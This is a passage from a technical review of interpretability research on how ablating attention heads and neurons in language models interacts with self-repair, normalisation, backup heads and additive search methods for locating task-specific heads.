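Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair is negative when ablating the head also reduces later components' total contribution to that logit, and Rushing and Nanda call this breakage.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on the 2 percent of tokens where their direct effects were largest. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied too much for a single figure, such as McGrath and colleagues' 70 percent, to describe. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another. Some heads in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects that had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

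Incomplete repair helps a search that starts with single ablations, because most important heads will still show some effect. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their effects won't change which ones count as important. This argument relies on main effects being sparse, and it doesn't protect borderline heads, which self-repair can push below the threshold.

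They also found that GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. A head can therefore be inactive on one set of prompts and active on another, so whether its interactions satisfy heredity depends partly on the prompts used.

Some of the repair came from a small number of neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in each of four models and examined the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B that layer has 11,008 neurons, but in over 40 percent of cases a single one restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The strongest neurons were often erasers that erased less after the ablation. Different neurons responded on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. The large interactions between a head and the neurons are therefore sparse on any one prompt, but a list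 of the neurons involved on one prompt may be of little use on the next.

### How normalisation makes every pair interact

Self-repair can also occur when no later head or neuron changes its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the length of that vector. Ablating a head usually makes the vector shorter, because components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions. If S′ is the factor after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head with nothing downstream

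change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Take a correct-token logit of 10, to which head A contributes 0.5, and suppose that ablating A makes the vector about 2 percent shorter, so that S/S′ = 1.02:

1. Without A, the remaining contributions add up to 9.5 on the old scale.
2. The smaller scaling factor multiplies them by 1.02, which gives 9.69.
3. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalisation has repaired 0.19.

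If A contributed only 0.2, the new logit would be 9.8 × 1.02 = 9.996, so A would have a clear direct effect but almost no leave-one-out effect.

If another head B contributes 0.5 with A intact, and removing B doesn't alter the scaling, then B contributes 0.51 with A ablated and the second difference is −0.01. The contribution of every other component to the logit changes in the same way, so almost no pair has an interaction of exactly zero. The 0.19 is the sum of all these small changes.

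This is a bigger problem for sparsity than for heredity. The interaction between A and B is proportional to B's own contribution, so it is zero if B contributes nothing. Even when A's leave-one-out effect vanishes, B's remains, so weak heredity holds. Sparsity fails if it means that most interactions are absent, but it can still hold as a claim about variance. A second difference of 0.01 gives a Fourier coefficient of size 0.0025, compared with about 0.25 for B's main effect. Variance depends on the square of the coefficient, so the main effect explains about 10,000 times as much. If all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small interacted this strongly, they would together explain about as much variance as one such head. However, these figures assume a nearly intact network, and ablating half the heads could change the scale by far more than 2 percent.

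The shortening is common. On the tokens where one late head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the ratio S/S′ exceeded 1 about 91 percent of the time under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and always under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation alone offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers. The figure is rough because they capped each token's value between 0 and 100 percent. They note it could instead mean that normalisation offsets more than the whole effect on 30 percent of the tokens.

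Backup heads interact even without this mechanism. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its search for the backups in GPT-2 small with normalisation's scaling factors fixed at their normal values. The known backups kept about 80 percent of the growth in their effects, while the average growth for other heads fell below zero. The search's ranking score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Normalisation thus seems to add small, widespread interactions that make the few large ones harder to distinguish.

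Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair need not be learned, since ablation puts the network in states that never occurred in training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and argues that the couplings responsible for self-repair exist before any ablation.

### Repair at different model sizes

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes on the indirect object task. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the resulting repair exactly into three parts: weaker copy suppression, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

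They then removed a similar direct contribution, about 0.8 logits, from each of six Pythia models and compared the results. To see how much the responding components mattered, they repeated the ablation while holding selected heads at their normal outputs. Each figure below is the loss in the logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of the direct contribution removed. A negative figure means the difference grew.

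| Model | Loss with free responses | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 1B | −28% | −16% | 103% |
| 1.4B | −4% | 50% | 66% |
| 2.8B | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 68% | 103% | 120% |

In the three smaller models, repair more than compensated for removing the retrieval heads, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would have judged the heads useless or slightly harmful. In the 12B model, about two thirds of the removed contribution stayed missing from the output, so ablation came much closer to measuring the heads' direct effects.

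This is partly because the larger models have less suppression to release. The suppressing heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the middle layers of smaller models overshoot and later heads correct the excess, but their evidence is correlational.

The larger models still have backups. In the 12B model, holding them fixed raised the loss by 0.30 logits, although the direct contributions of all the responding heads had grown by only 0.07 in total. The response was also spread over more heads. On the prompts used to select the backups, 90 percent of the positive response came from one head in the 1B model and from 34 heads in the 12B model. So as these models grow, single ablations become more informative, but the remaining interactions seem to involve more heads. The comparison covers a single task with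 templated sentences, and mostly one family of models.

### Ablating heads and neurons together

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, ablated a group of attention heads and a group of MLP neurons, separately and together, in six medical language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The neurons' weights had a marked influence on answers to medical exam questions. The response variable was apparently the logit margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one.

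In AlphaMed-8B, ablating the heads lowered the response by 5.557, ablating the neurons lowered it by 2.071, and ablating both lowered it by 5.822. The separate losses add up to 7.628, so the joint loss was 1.806 smaller than expected from their sum, a relative difference of −0.237.

Shreyas and colleagues call this redundancy, but it has the opposite sign from that of backup heads, which matter more once the primary heads are gone. The neurons contributed 2.071 with the heads intact and only 5.822 − 5.557 = 0.265 without them. This could mean that the neurons rely on what the heads provide, or that there was little margin left to lose.

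The interaction fits both hierarchy and heredity. The averaged main effects are about 4.65 for the heads and 1.17 for the neurons, while the textbook interaction is 0.90 in size. The two main effects account for nearly 97 percent of the variance across the four settings. Both parents are clearly active, whether one averages their effects or measures them from the intact model. However, the experimenters chose these groups, so the result is only weak evidence about individual heads and neurons.

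In the other five models the interaction was at most 0.36 in size, and its sign varied. A small interaction can still be large relative to the main effects, as in AFM-OpenMed, where the interaction was 0.122 and the separate effects added up to 0.180. Each figure comes from a single measurement with no estimate of its variability, and nobody has replicated the test, so Shreyas and colleagues interpret only the AlphaMed-8B result.

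Another of their experiments hints that neurons back each other up. They gave all the weights through which a neuron writes to the residual stream the same magnitude but kept their signs. In MedGemma, doing this to the top-ranked neuron lowered the margin by 0.036, while doing it to the top eight together lowered it by 0.432. If the top-ranked neuron has the largest individual effect of the eight, additive effects could total at most eight times 0.036, or 0.288.

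*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) zeroed a head and an MLP block, separately and together, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It describes the three interactions it measured as non-negligible. Its relative measure uses absolute values, so it cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy.

In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The evidence that its method finds such backups in other models is weaker. In all eight of the other models, adding the induction heads it selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but in only five did it work better than adding the model's next-ranked induction heads.

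## Graded ablation: are the compensating parts already active?

An ordinary ablation compares only two settings, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that was already responding to the lost component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a preprint from October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu vary the strength of the ablation. They conclude that compensating parts already work against the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. If that is right, these parts have effects of their own, and the usual objection to heredity, which is based on backup heads, is much weaker.

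### The task and the dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether statements were true or false. They took facts from a public collection and paired each with a false copy that differed only in the attribute it asserted. For example, one statement might place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other in Rome. They tested each model on the pairs it judged correctly, which numbered from 478 to 598 depending on the model. The response is the verdict margin, the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

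In each model they ablated a "core" of one or two neurons. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement. At dose λ, they set the activation to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its own value and the partner's value, where it carries no information about whether the statement is true. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, which inverts its signal, and doses below −1 exaggerate the inversion.

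Ordinary ablations also apply a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 for the true statement, which more than inverts the signal, and +2 for the false one, which doubles it. Mean ablation is close to dose 0 on average, but it can be far off for a single pair. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating head 9.6 gave a dose outside −1 to +1 on 40 percent of pairs.

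### Measuring a later part at each dose

The measurement takes two steps:

1. Set the core to dose λ and let all later parts recompute.
2. Replace one later part's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, in a run where the core receives the same dose on that statement's own scale. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the part's effect, E(λ).

An effect is positive when the part supports the right verdict and negative when the part opposes it. The later parts were mostly single neurons, with some single directions in the outputs of heads and MLP blocks.

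Inverting the core lowered the verdict margin by between 52.7 percent (Llama) and 56.6 percent (Mistral). That is a large effect for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands, and it fits effect sparsity. But inversion changes the dose by two units, from 1 to −1. If the response is roughly linear, only removing the signal (dose 0) would lower the margin by about half as much.

For the later parts, Ahmad and colleagues propose a linear law:

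E(λ) = own + gain × λ.

They fitted it at doses +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts ("own") for true and false statements but one shared gain. Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. The gain was negative for 52 ("counterweights") and positive for 16 ("relays"). Of the other 13, seven had no measurable gain and six narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

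A part that switches on only after a certain loss should show a flat response followed by a rise. To check for this, the fitted lines were frozen and then tested at new doses of +½ and −½, where they explained between 65 percent (Mistral) and 91 percent (Llama) of the variance. This is good evidence against abrupt switching in most of the parts, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's noise-weighted squared error, but the curvature is small, and including it changed the typical gain by less than 3 percent.

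The response levels off beyond full inversion (a dose of −1). Only ten of the 68 parts kept following their fitted lines past that point, so the law can't be trusted for ablations outside the range it was fitted on.

### What the law means for heredity

The core can be treated as a factor with two levels, clean (+1) and inverted (−1). The later part's effect is own + gain when the core is clean and own − gain when it is inverted. Its main effect, the average of the two, is therefore own, and the standard interaction, half their difference, is gain. If the second level is dose 0 instead, which is closer to an ordinary ablation, the main effect is own + gain/2 and the interaction is gain/2. The match with a factorial experiment is not exact, because the value substituted in step 2 changes with the dose, whereas zero ablation always substitutes the same value.

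A negative gain can arise without a special repair mechanism. Suppose the core adds λ to the margin, and a later neuron copies the core's signal with a weight of −0.3. The neuron's effect is −0.3 in the clean model, 0 at dose 0 and +0.3 when the core is inverted. At that last dose the neuron pushes the margin toward the right verdict, but it hasn't taken over the task; it still counteracts the core, whose signal now pushes toward the wrong verdict. The neuron is active in the clean model, like the erasing component in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, so heredity holds when effects are measured from that baseline.

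A perfect backup can follow the same law. With own = 1 and gain = −1, a part contributes nothing in the clean model, 1 at dose 0 and 2 at dose −1, so its response is as straight as the counterweight's. You therefore can't tell from a straight line alone whether a compensating part was already active, because that depends on whether own and gain cancel.

Four parts of the Mistral model illustrate the possibilities. Their effects are calculated from the published fits. The model's average verdict margin is about 5.8.

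| Part | Own | Gain | Clean (+1) | No signal (0) | Inverted (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8773, layer 31 | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| A direction in head 20, layer 22 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Neuron 4907, layer 24 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Neuron 5072, layer 24 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Neuron 8773 opposes the verdict in the clean model and looks inactive once the core is inverted. Neuron 4907 looks inactive in the clean model and active once the core is inverted, and its fit almost exactly matches that of a small perfect backup. The fit averages over true and false statements, however, so the apparent inactivity could also come from opposite effects that cancel out. The direction in head 20 counts as a counterweight by its gain, but it supports the right verdict at every dose in the table.

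### Testing heredity on the published fits

The fits allow a rough test of strong heredity. If an effect counts as active when it exceeds 1 percent of the model's average verdict margin, 11 of the 68 gains are active: none in Llama, four in Gemma, two in Qwen and five in Mistral. Ten of these eleven parts also have an active clean effect, the exception being neuron 4907. When effects are averaged over the clean and inverted core instead, all eleven parts have an active effect. Under either definition, strong heredity holds much more often than the backup heads of GPT-2 small would suggest.

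Significance tests are less favourable, because six parts of the Llama model have reliable gains but no reliable clean effect. However, each of the six gains is below 0.1 percent of the verdict margin, so a search would lose little by missing them.

Ahmad and colleagues also selected the parts in a way that favours heredity. They scanned the weights for parts whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", and found 6,310 in Qwen alone. A part that directly changes the logits of these verdict words is more likely than a random part to affect the verdict in the clean model. Because of this selection, the figure of 68 out of 81 can't be used to estimate how common such interactions are in the whole network.

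Weak heredity was guaranteed to hold in this experiment because the core, which was chosen for its large effect, is a parent of every measured interaction. Neither of two interchangeable parts could have served as the core, because ablating one has little effect when the other can replace it.

In Mistral, inverting both core neurons changed the effects of the opposing parts by more, on average, than the sum of the changes from inverting each alone. A part's response to one core neuron therefore depends on the other, a three-way interaction that pairwise couplings don't capture. Ahmad and colleagues describe the excess as general at low doses, but in Gemma the separate changes were 0.34 and 0.13, and the joint change was 0.43, slightly less than their sum. At the strongest dose, the joint change in Mistral was also below the sum.

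They compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later part reads from it. This alignment, computed from the weights alone, predicted the ranking of the gains by size fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. A search that doesn't rely on heredity could therefore use it to choose pairs before running any ablations. But it doesn't predict the sign of the gain, and it misses couplings that work through attention patterns.

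### The name movers as a graded core

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they selected followed the law, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had by far the strongest negative gain, at −0.89. The other six were name mover 10.0, four of the backups that Wang and colleagues identified (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9), and head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues also count as a backup.

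This partly answers a question that Wang and colleagues' experiment left open. The four backups responded while name mover 10.0 could still compensate, so at least some of their response does not depend on losing all three name movers. Their gains were small, between −0.02 and −0.13, and they might respond more strongly if all three were lost.

The preprint concludes more broadly that the backup behaviour in this circuit releases a coupling already active in the clean model. A negative gain alone doesn't establish that the coupling is active in the sense that matters for heredity. Head 10.0 has a negative gain, yet Wang and colleagues found that it raises the logit of the correct name in the intact model. For the backups, the own and gain terms could nearly cancel, and the preprint tabulates only the gains. Strong heredity is therefore untested for the heads that prompted the objection. Ahmad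 and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out parts that are inactive in the clean model and become active only under ablation.

Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, responded nonlinearly to the dose. Applying the dose to 10.7 as well as to the name movers made the response nearly linear and changed the gain from about −0.07 to −0.27. This suggests that 11.10's response to the name movers depends on what 10.7 does, as McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression would predict. A search restricted to pairs could underestimate such a head.

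### Why normalisation looks less important here

Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5 percent of the change in a later part's effect. Rushing and Nanda measure a different quantity, and their rough estimate is that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of an ablated head's direct effect in many layers.

The 4.5 percent measures the response of a single neuron in each of three models, whereas the 30 percent adds up small changes across all parts. In Qwen, for example, the neuron with the strongest response had a clean effect of −2.86 on true statements. At a dose of −7, normalisation multiplied the contributions of later parts by about 0.89, which would weaken this neuron's opposition by 0.31. Its effect actually changed by 6.94, and it went from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Normalisation can't explain that result, because multiplying by a positive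 number can't reverse a sign.

The intervention also differs, because deletion usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas the graded swap can lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their limit does not apply to deletion. Their result supports the claim that a few strong interactions exist apart from normalisation, but it does not refute Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

### Opposing contributions in 18 models

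If compensation often consists of released opposition, intact models should contain plenty of opposition. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured it in 18 models, six of which he had trained. He split the logit of each predicted token into the direct contributions of individual neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's output). The contributions that lowered the logit added up to a median of seven times the net total, or about 7 units of opposition for every 8 units of support.

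*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a related pattern between layers, in which an MLP block's output tends to point against the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks just before it.

Opposition on this scale makes it plausible that some parts already act as counterweights before any ablation, but it doesn't show that they respond to any particular component. The opposition is also spread across many parts that each contribute very little. Oskin looked for components dedicated to suppressing a rival token and found none. Most of the opposing parts would have main effects far below any sensible threshold, so a search based on single ablations would classify them as inactive even though their combined effect is large.

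His measurements also show how much a claim of sparsity depends on which total is used. In his main model, a copy of the GPT-2 small architecture with 46,080 neurons and attention channels, the 53 largest contributions reached 90 percent of the net logit, but it took 23,971 to reach 90 percent of the sum of absolute contributions. Both counts cover only direct contributions. Removing the strongest components lowered the logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components changed their outputs.

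Oskin also searched for small sets of components that could produce the predicted token with every other component at that position set to zero. The median set had eight members. When he ran the search from two different starting points, a fifth of the pairs of sets had no member in common, so either set could produce the token without the other. That resembles interchangeable heads, but the test measures only whether the model still outputs the same token, so additive contributions could give the same result.

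## Finding task-specific heads by assuming sparse, additive effects

By assuming that few heads matter and that their effects add up, researchers can find those heads without ablating each one separately. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu et al., 2026) uses this approach in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 100 runs were enough to identify five important heads out of 1,024. Removing those five cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 78.5 percent to about 38 percent.

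### How the search works

The search has three steps:

1. Ablate a random set of heads by setting their outputs to zero, and record the model's accuracy on a small set of questions (100 for maths). Repeat this with 100 or 200 different sets.
2. Fit an additive model, in which the accuracy in each run is a baseline plus one coefficient for every ablated head, plus an error.
3. Keep the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

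Bair and colleagues ablated between 1 and 5 percent of the heads per run, depending on the model and task. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, they ablated 2 percent, or about 20 heads. Their preferred design ablates each head in about the same number of runs, which here is only two.

With 1,024 unknown coefficients and 100 measurements, infinitely many additive models fit the data perfectly. Bair and colleagues choose among them with the Lasso, a regression that minimises

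(1/2M) × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values),

where M is the number of runs and λ is set to 0.01. The second term penalises every nonzero coefficient, so the Lasso sets most of them to exactly zero. This is where the method assumes sparsity.

The model has no interaction terms, so it treats the heads' effects as additive. Bair and colleagues assume only that the few important heads have roughly additive effects near the intact network.

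### Why a hundred runs can be enough

If only one of 1,024 heads matters, ten ablation runs can identify it, whereas ablating heads one at a time could take more than a thousand. Each head gets a unique ten-digit binary number, and run i ablates every head whose i-th digit is 1. Accuracy falls only in the runs where the important head's digit is 1, so the ten results reveal its number.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a mostly zero list of numbers from few measurements, extends this to several important heads. Finding k important heads among N requires a number of runs roughly proportional to k log(N/k). For five heads out of 1,024, k log(N/k) is about 27, which must still be multiplied by a constant to give the number of runs. Doubling the total number of heads would add only three or four to the 27.

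The binary scheme ablates 512 heads at a time, which would break any language model. Ablating fewer heads keeps the model working, but each run then gives less information. A run that is equally likely to include or miss the important head gives one bit. When each run ablates 2 percent of the heads, the average is about 0.14 bits, so identifying a single head, which takes ten bits, needs at least 71 runs.

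A hundred runs is therefore close to the minimum, and some heads can still be confused with each other. If each head is missing from two runs chosen at random, there are 4,950 possible pairs of runs for 1,024 heads, so an important head has about a one in five chance of being missing from the same two runs as another head. Those two heads are aliases, as A and BC were in the four-run experiment, so no regression can separate their effects.

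The fit treats interactions as noise. If B and C interact, the extra effect appears only in runs that ablate both. Because the ablated sets are random, those runs don't consistently include or exclude an unrelated head A. A small part of the interaction goes into the coefficients of B and C, and the rest goes into the error. This does little harm when interactions are small or rare in the data. At 20 heads per run, 100 runs include at most 19,000 of the 523,776 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, so more than 96 percent of pairs are never ablated together.

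### What removing five heads does

The table gives the average loss over three random seeds after removing the five heads found for each task. The losses are in percentage points, except for swearing, where they are the percentage drop in the number of swear words the model produced. MBPP is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
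| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |

Average accuracy over four general benchmarks fell by less than 4 points in every case, although accuracy on single benchmarks sometimes fell further. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, removing the rhyming heads lowered accuracy by about 10 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points on GSM8K and less than 3 on the other tasks. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with averages lowered accuracy by 36 points, similar to the 41 points lost when they were replaced with zeros, so the result doesn't depend on zero ablation.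 Removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, which suggests that they matter for calculation in general.

These results support sparsity among main effects, at least for these four skills. Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly, but their figures are mixed. The loss on code grows with size in the Llama models, while the loss on maths is smaller in the 14B Qwen model than in the 3B one.

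They compared their method with two searches that ablate heads one at a time. The first tests each head once and keeps the five whose ablation lowers performance the most, which takes 1,024 runs in Llama-3.1-8B. The second removes the head whose ablation lowers performance the most, tests the remaining heads again, and repeats until it has removed five, which takes about 5,120 runs.

| Task | Repeated search | Single pass | Random sets, one comparison | Random sets, average of three seeds |
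|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 |

The claimed saving of up to 50 times is relative to the repeated search, which found more damaging heads on every task. The saving is 5 to 10 times relative to the single pass. The direct comparison also makes the random sets look better than they should, because they did worse in all four tasks when averaged over three seeds.

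These run counts also exclude the runs needed to choose the number of runs and the ablation rate. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three rates and keeping the setting whose heads do the most damage when ablated. That takes 1,800 runs if none are reused between settings, which is more than the single pass. The method saves work only if good settings carry over from one task or model to another.

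### Do the effects add up?

Bair and colleagues take the method's success as evidence for the additive approximation. They do not report how well the fitted coefficients predict accuracy in new runs, which would test the approximation directly. They compared their search with *ProxySPEX*, which also estimates interactions, and the two methods found heads that did similar damage (41.1 points against 41.9). But that comparison measures only the damage from the five chosen heads, and both methods could find the same strong heads even if those heads interact.

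The maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B appear to interact. The two most important are 16.21 and 15.13 (in the notation used for GPT-2 small). The single pass listed 16.21 first and 15.13 second, while the random-set search listed 15.13 first. Removing only the first head in the random-set list lowered performance by 28.1 points. If both lists are in order of importance, removing either head alone lowers performance by about 28 points or more. Additive effects would then give a joint loss of at least 56 points, but removing both heads lowered performance by 35.

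The heads are therefore synergistic, meaning they contribute more together than the sum of what each contributes alone. This makes sense because *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and 15.13 to the second. A calculation needs both numbers, so removing either head causes most of the performance loss that removing both would cause.

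Suppose removing either head alone loses 28 points and removing both loses 35. The averaged main effects are then 17.5 each, and the textbook interaction is 10.5. Hierarchy and strong heredity both hold, and the main effects account for about 85 percent of the variance across the four settings. An additive model therefore describes the whole table fairly well, but adding the two single-head losses predicts a loss of 56 from removing both, instead of 35.

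The search could find these heads despite the interaction because it rarely ablated them together. At a 2 percent ablation rate, the chance that any of the 100 runs ablates both is only about 4 percent, so the fitted coefficients are close to leave-one-out effects.

The swearing results fit additivity less well. All the searches ranked head 11.2 first, and removing it alone lowered the score by 81.8 percent. Removing it together with the other four heads chosen by the single pass, which had the next largest individual effects, lowered the score by only 59.9 percent. Removing the four extra heads apparently restored some of the swearing, although the search had chosen each of them because removing it alone lowered the score. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the search used only six prompts and the test only 12.

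A clearer failure involves what Bair and colleagues call universal heads. These are a few heads, mostly in the first two layers, that many tasks depend on. Removing head 1.29 from Llama-3.1-8B lowers GSM8K accuracy from 78.5 to 1.2 percent, and removing 1.31 lowers it to 1.3 percent. The two losses add up to nearly twice the model's original accuracy. If accuracy is also near zero with both heads removed, their averaged main effects are about 39 points each and their textbook interaction is about 38.

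These heads interact with the maths heads too, because once accuracy is near zero, removing 16.21 can hardly lower it further. Bair and colleagues filter universal heads out of their results and study them separately. The remaining heads may look more additive partly because of this filtering and partly because accuracy cannot fall below zero.

### Every subset of five heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, measured joint effects on the log-probability of the right answer, which has no such floor. He used three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 25 short questions for each of six task types. For each model and task, he ablated every head separately and chose five whose removal hurt performance on that task more than on the others. He then ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of each set of five.

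Together with the intact model, this gives a full factorial experiment on five heads. Quirke's appendix gives the losses from single heads and from all five together. The difference between the joint loss and the sum of the single losses is the total departure from additivity. Six of the 18 combinations allow a complete comparison, shown here in nats.

| Model and task | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Shortfall |
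|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 | 5% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 | 10% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 | 10% |
| Llama, digit properties | 0.631 | 0.545 | 14% |
| Qwen, digit properties | 0.286 | 0.242 | 15% |
| Mistral, digit properties | 0.718 | 0.543 | 24% |

The sum of the single losses matches the joint loss to within about a quarter in every case, which is a good approximation for ranking heads. The joint loss is always smaller than the sum, whereas backup heads would make it larger. The interaction between 16.21 and 15.13 goes in the same direction.

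However, Quirke chose these heads because ablating each one alone had a selective effect. Two heads that could fully replace each other would not have been chosen, so the table can't show how often such pairs occur. The total can also be small because larger interactions of opposite sign cancel out among the ten pairs and the higher-order groups.

The loss is spread more evenly across the heads in some sets than in others. In Qwen, one arithmetic head, 23.12, accounts for 0.258 nats alone, while no other head in its set accounts for more than 0.05. In Llama, the five heads for digit properties account for between 0.095 and 0.177 nats each. A search for one dominant head would work in the first case but would miss most of the effect in the second.

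### Sparse or only uneven?

Quirke also tested whether ablating random sets of heads could recover the heads he had found by ablating one at a time. He first ablated 32 heads in each of 256 runs, then eight heads in each of 1,024 runs. Both designs ablate each of Llama's 1,024 heads about eight times, but the second leaves the network much closer to normal in each run.

For the first design he used orthogonal matching pursuit, a relative of the Lasso that adds one head at a time, choosing whichever best explains what the heads already chosen do not. It stopped at 20 heads per task. The random sets recovered Qwen's dominant arithmetic head, 23.12, and the strongest of Llama's heads for digit properties, but not all of the five-head sets.

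The results are what one would expect if sparsity holds for some tasks and not others. Quirke compared the chosen sets of heads with random sets, and the chosen sets were unusually damaging in every case he checked. Arithmetic, digit properties and clock times in Qwen came closest to having only a few important heads. Several tasks in Llama and Mistral instead had many heads with mild effects, a pattern he calls broad-tailed.

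A broad tail makes recovery harder because ablating the mild heads also affects each run's result. Suppose ablating any one of 500 mild heads worsens performance by 0.02 nats. If each run ablates 32 of Llama's heads, an average of about 16 will be mild ones, and their combined effect will vary between runs by roughly 0.08 nats. That variation is nearly as large as the weaker heads' individual effects for digit properties, even though no mild head would stand out alone.

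Bair and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared their maths heads with those from the single pass. With 100 runs, the two searches' top two heads agreed half the time on average, and their top five agreed a third of the time. With 300 runs, the figures rose to 67 and 53 percent. They explain the low agreement by noting that only heads 16.21 and 15.13 matter much, so the rest of the list consists of heads that are hard to tell apart. If so, the maths skill depends on fewer heads than a list of five implies.

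Their search also failed on one kind of task in the 8B model. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, removing the top five heads lowered scores by less than 4 points in each subject, and neither kind of one-by-one search found heads whose removal did large damage. The knowledge could be spread over many heads, lie mostly outside the attention heads, or depend on heads that can compensate for one another's removal. Single ablations and additive fits can't distinguish these explanations. In Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, removing one head lowered scores to about chance.

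### Additive models of much smaller components

A stronger test of additivity is to fit coefficients on one set of ablations and use them to predict the effects of another. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) had already done this in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, mainly for image classifiers. Their method, COAR, ablates random sets of components and fits a linear regression for each image to predict the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

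They used far more runs than Bair and colleagues, because they wanted a coefficient for every component instead of a short list:

| Model | Components | Ablation rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

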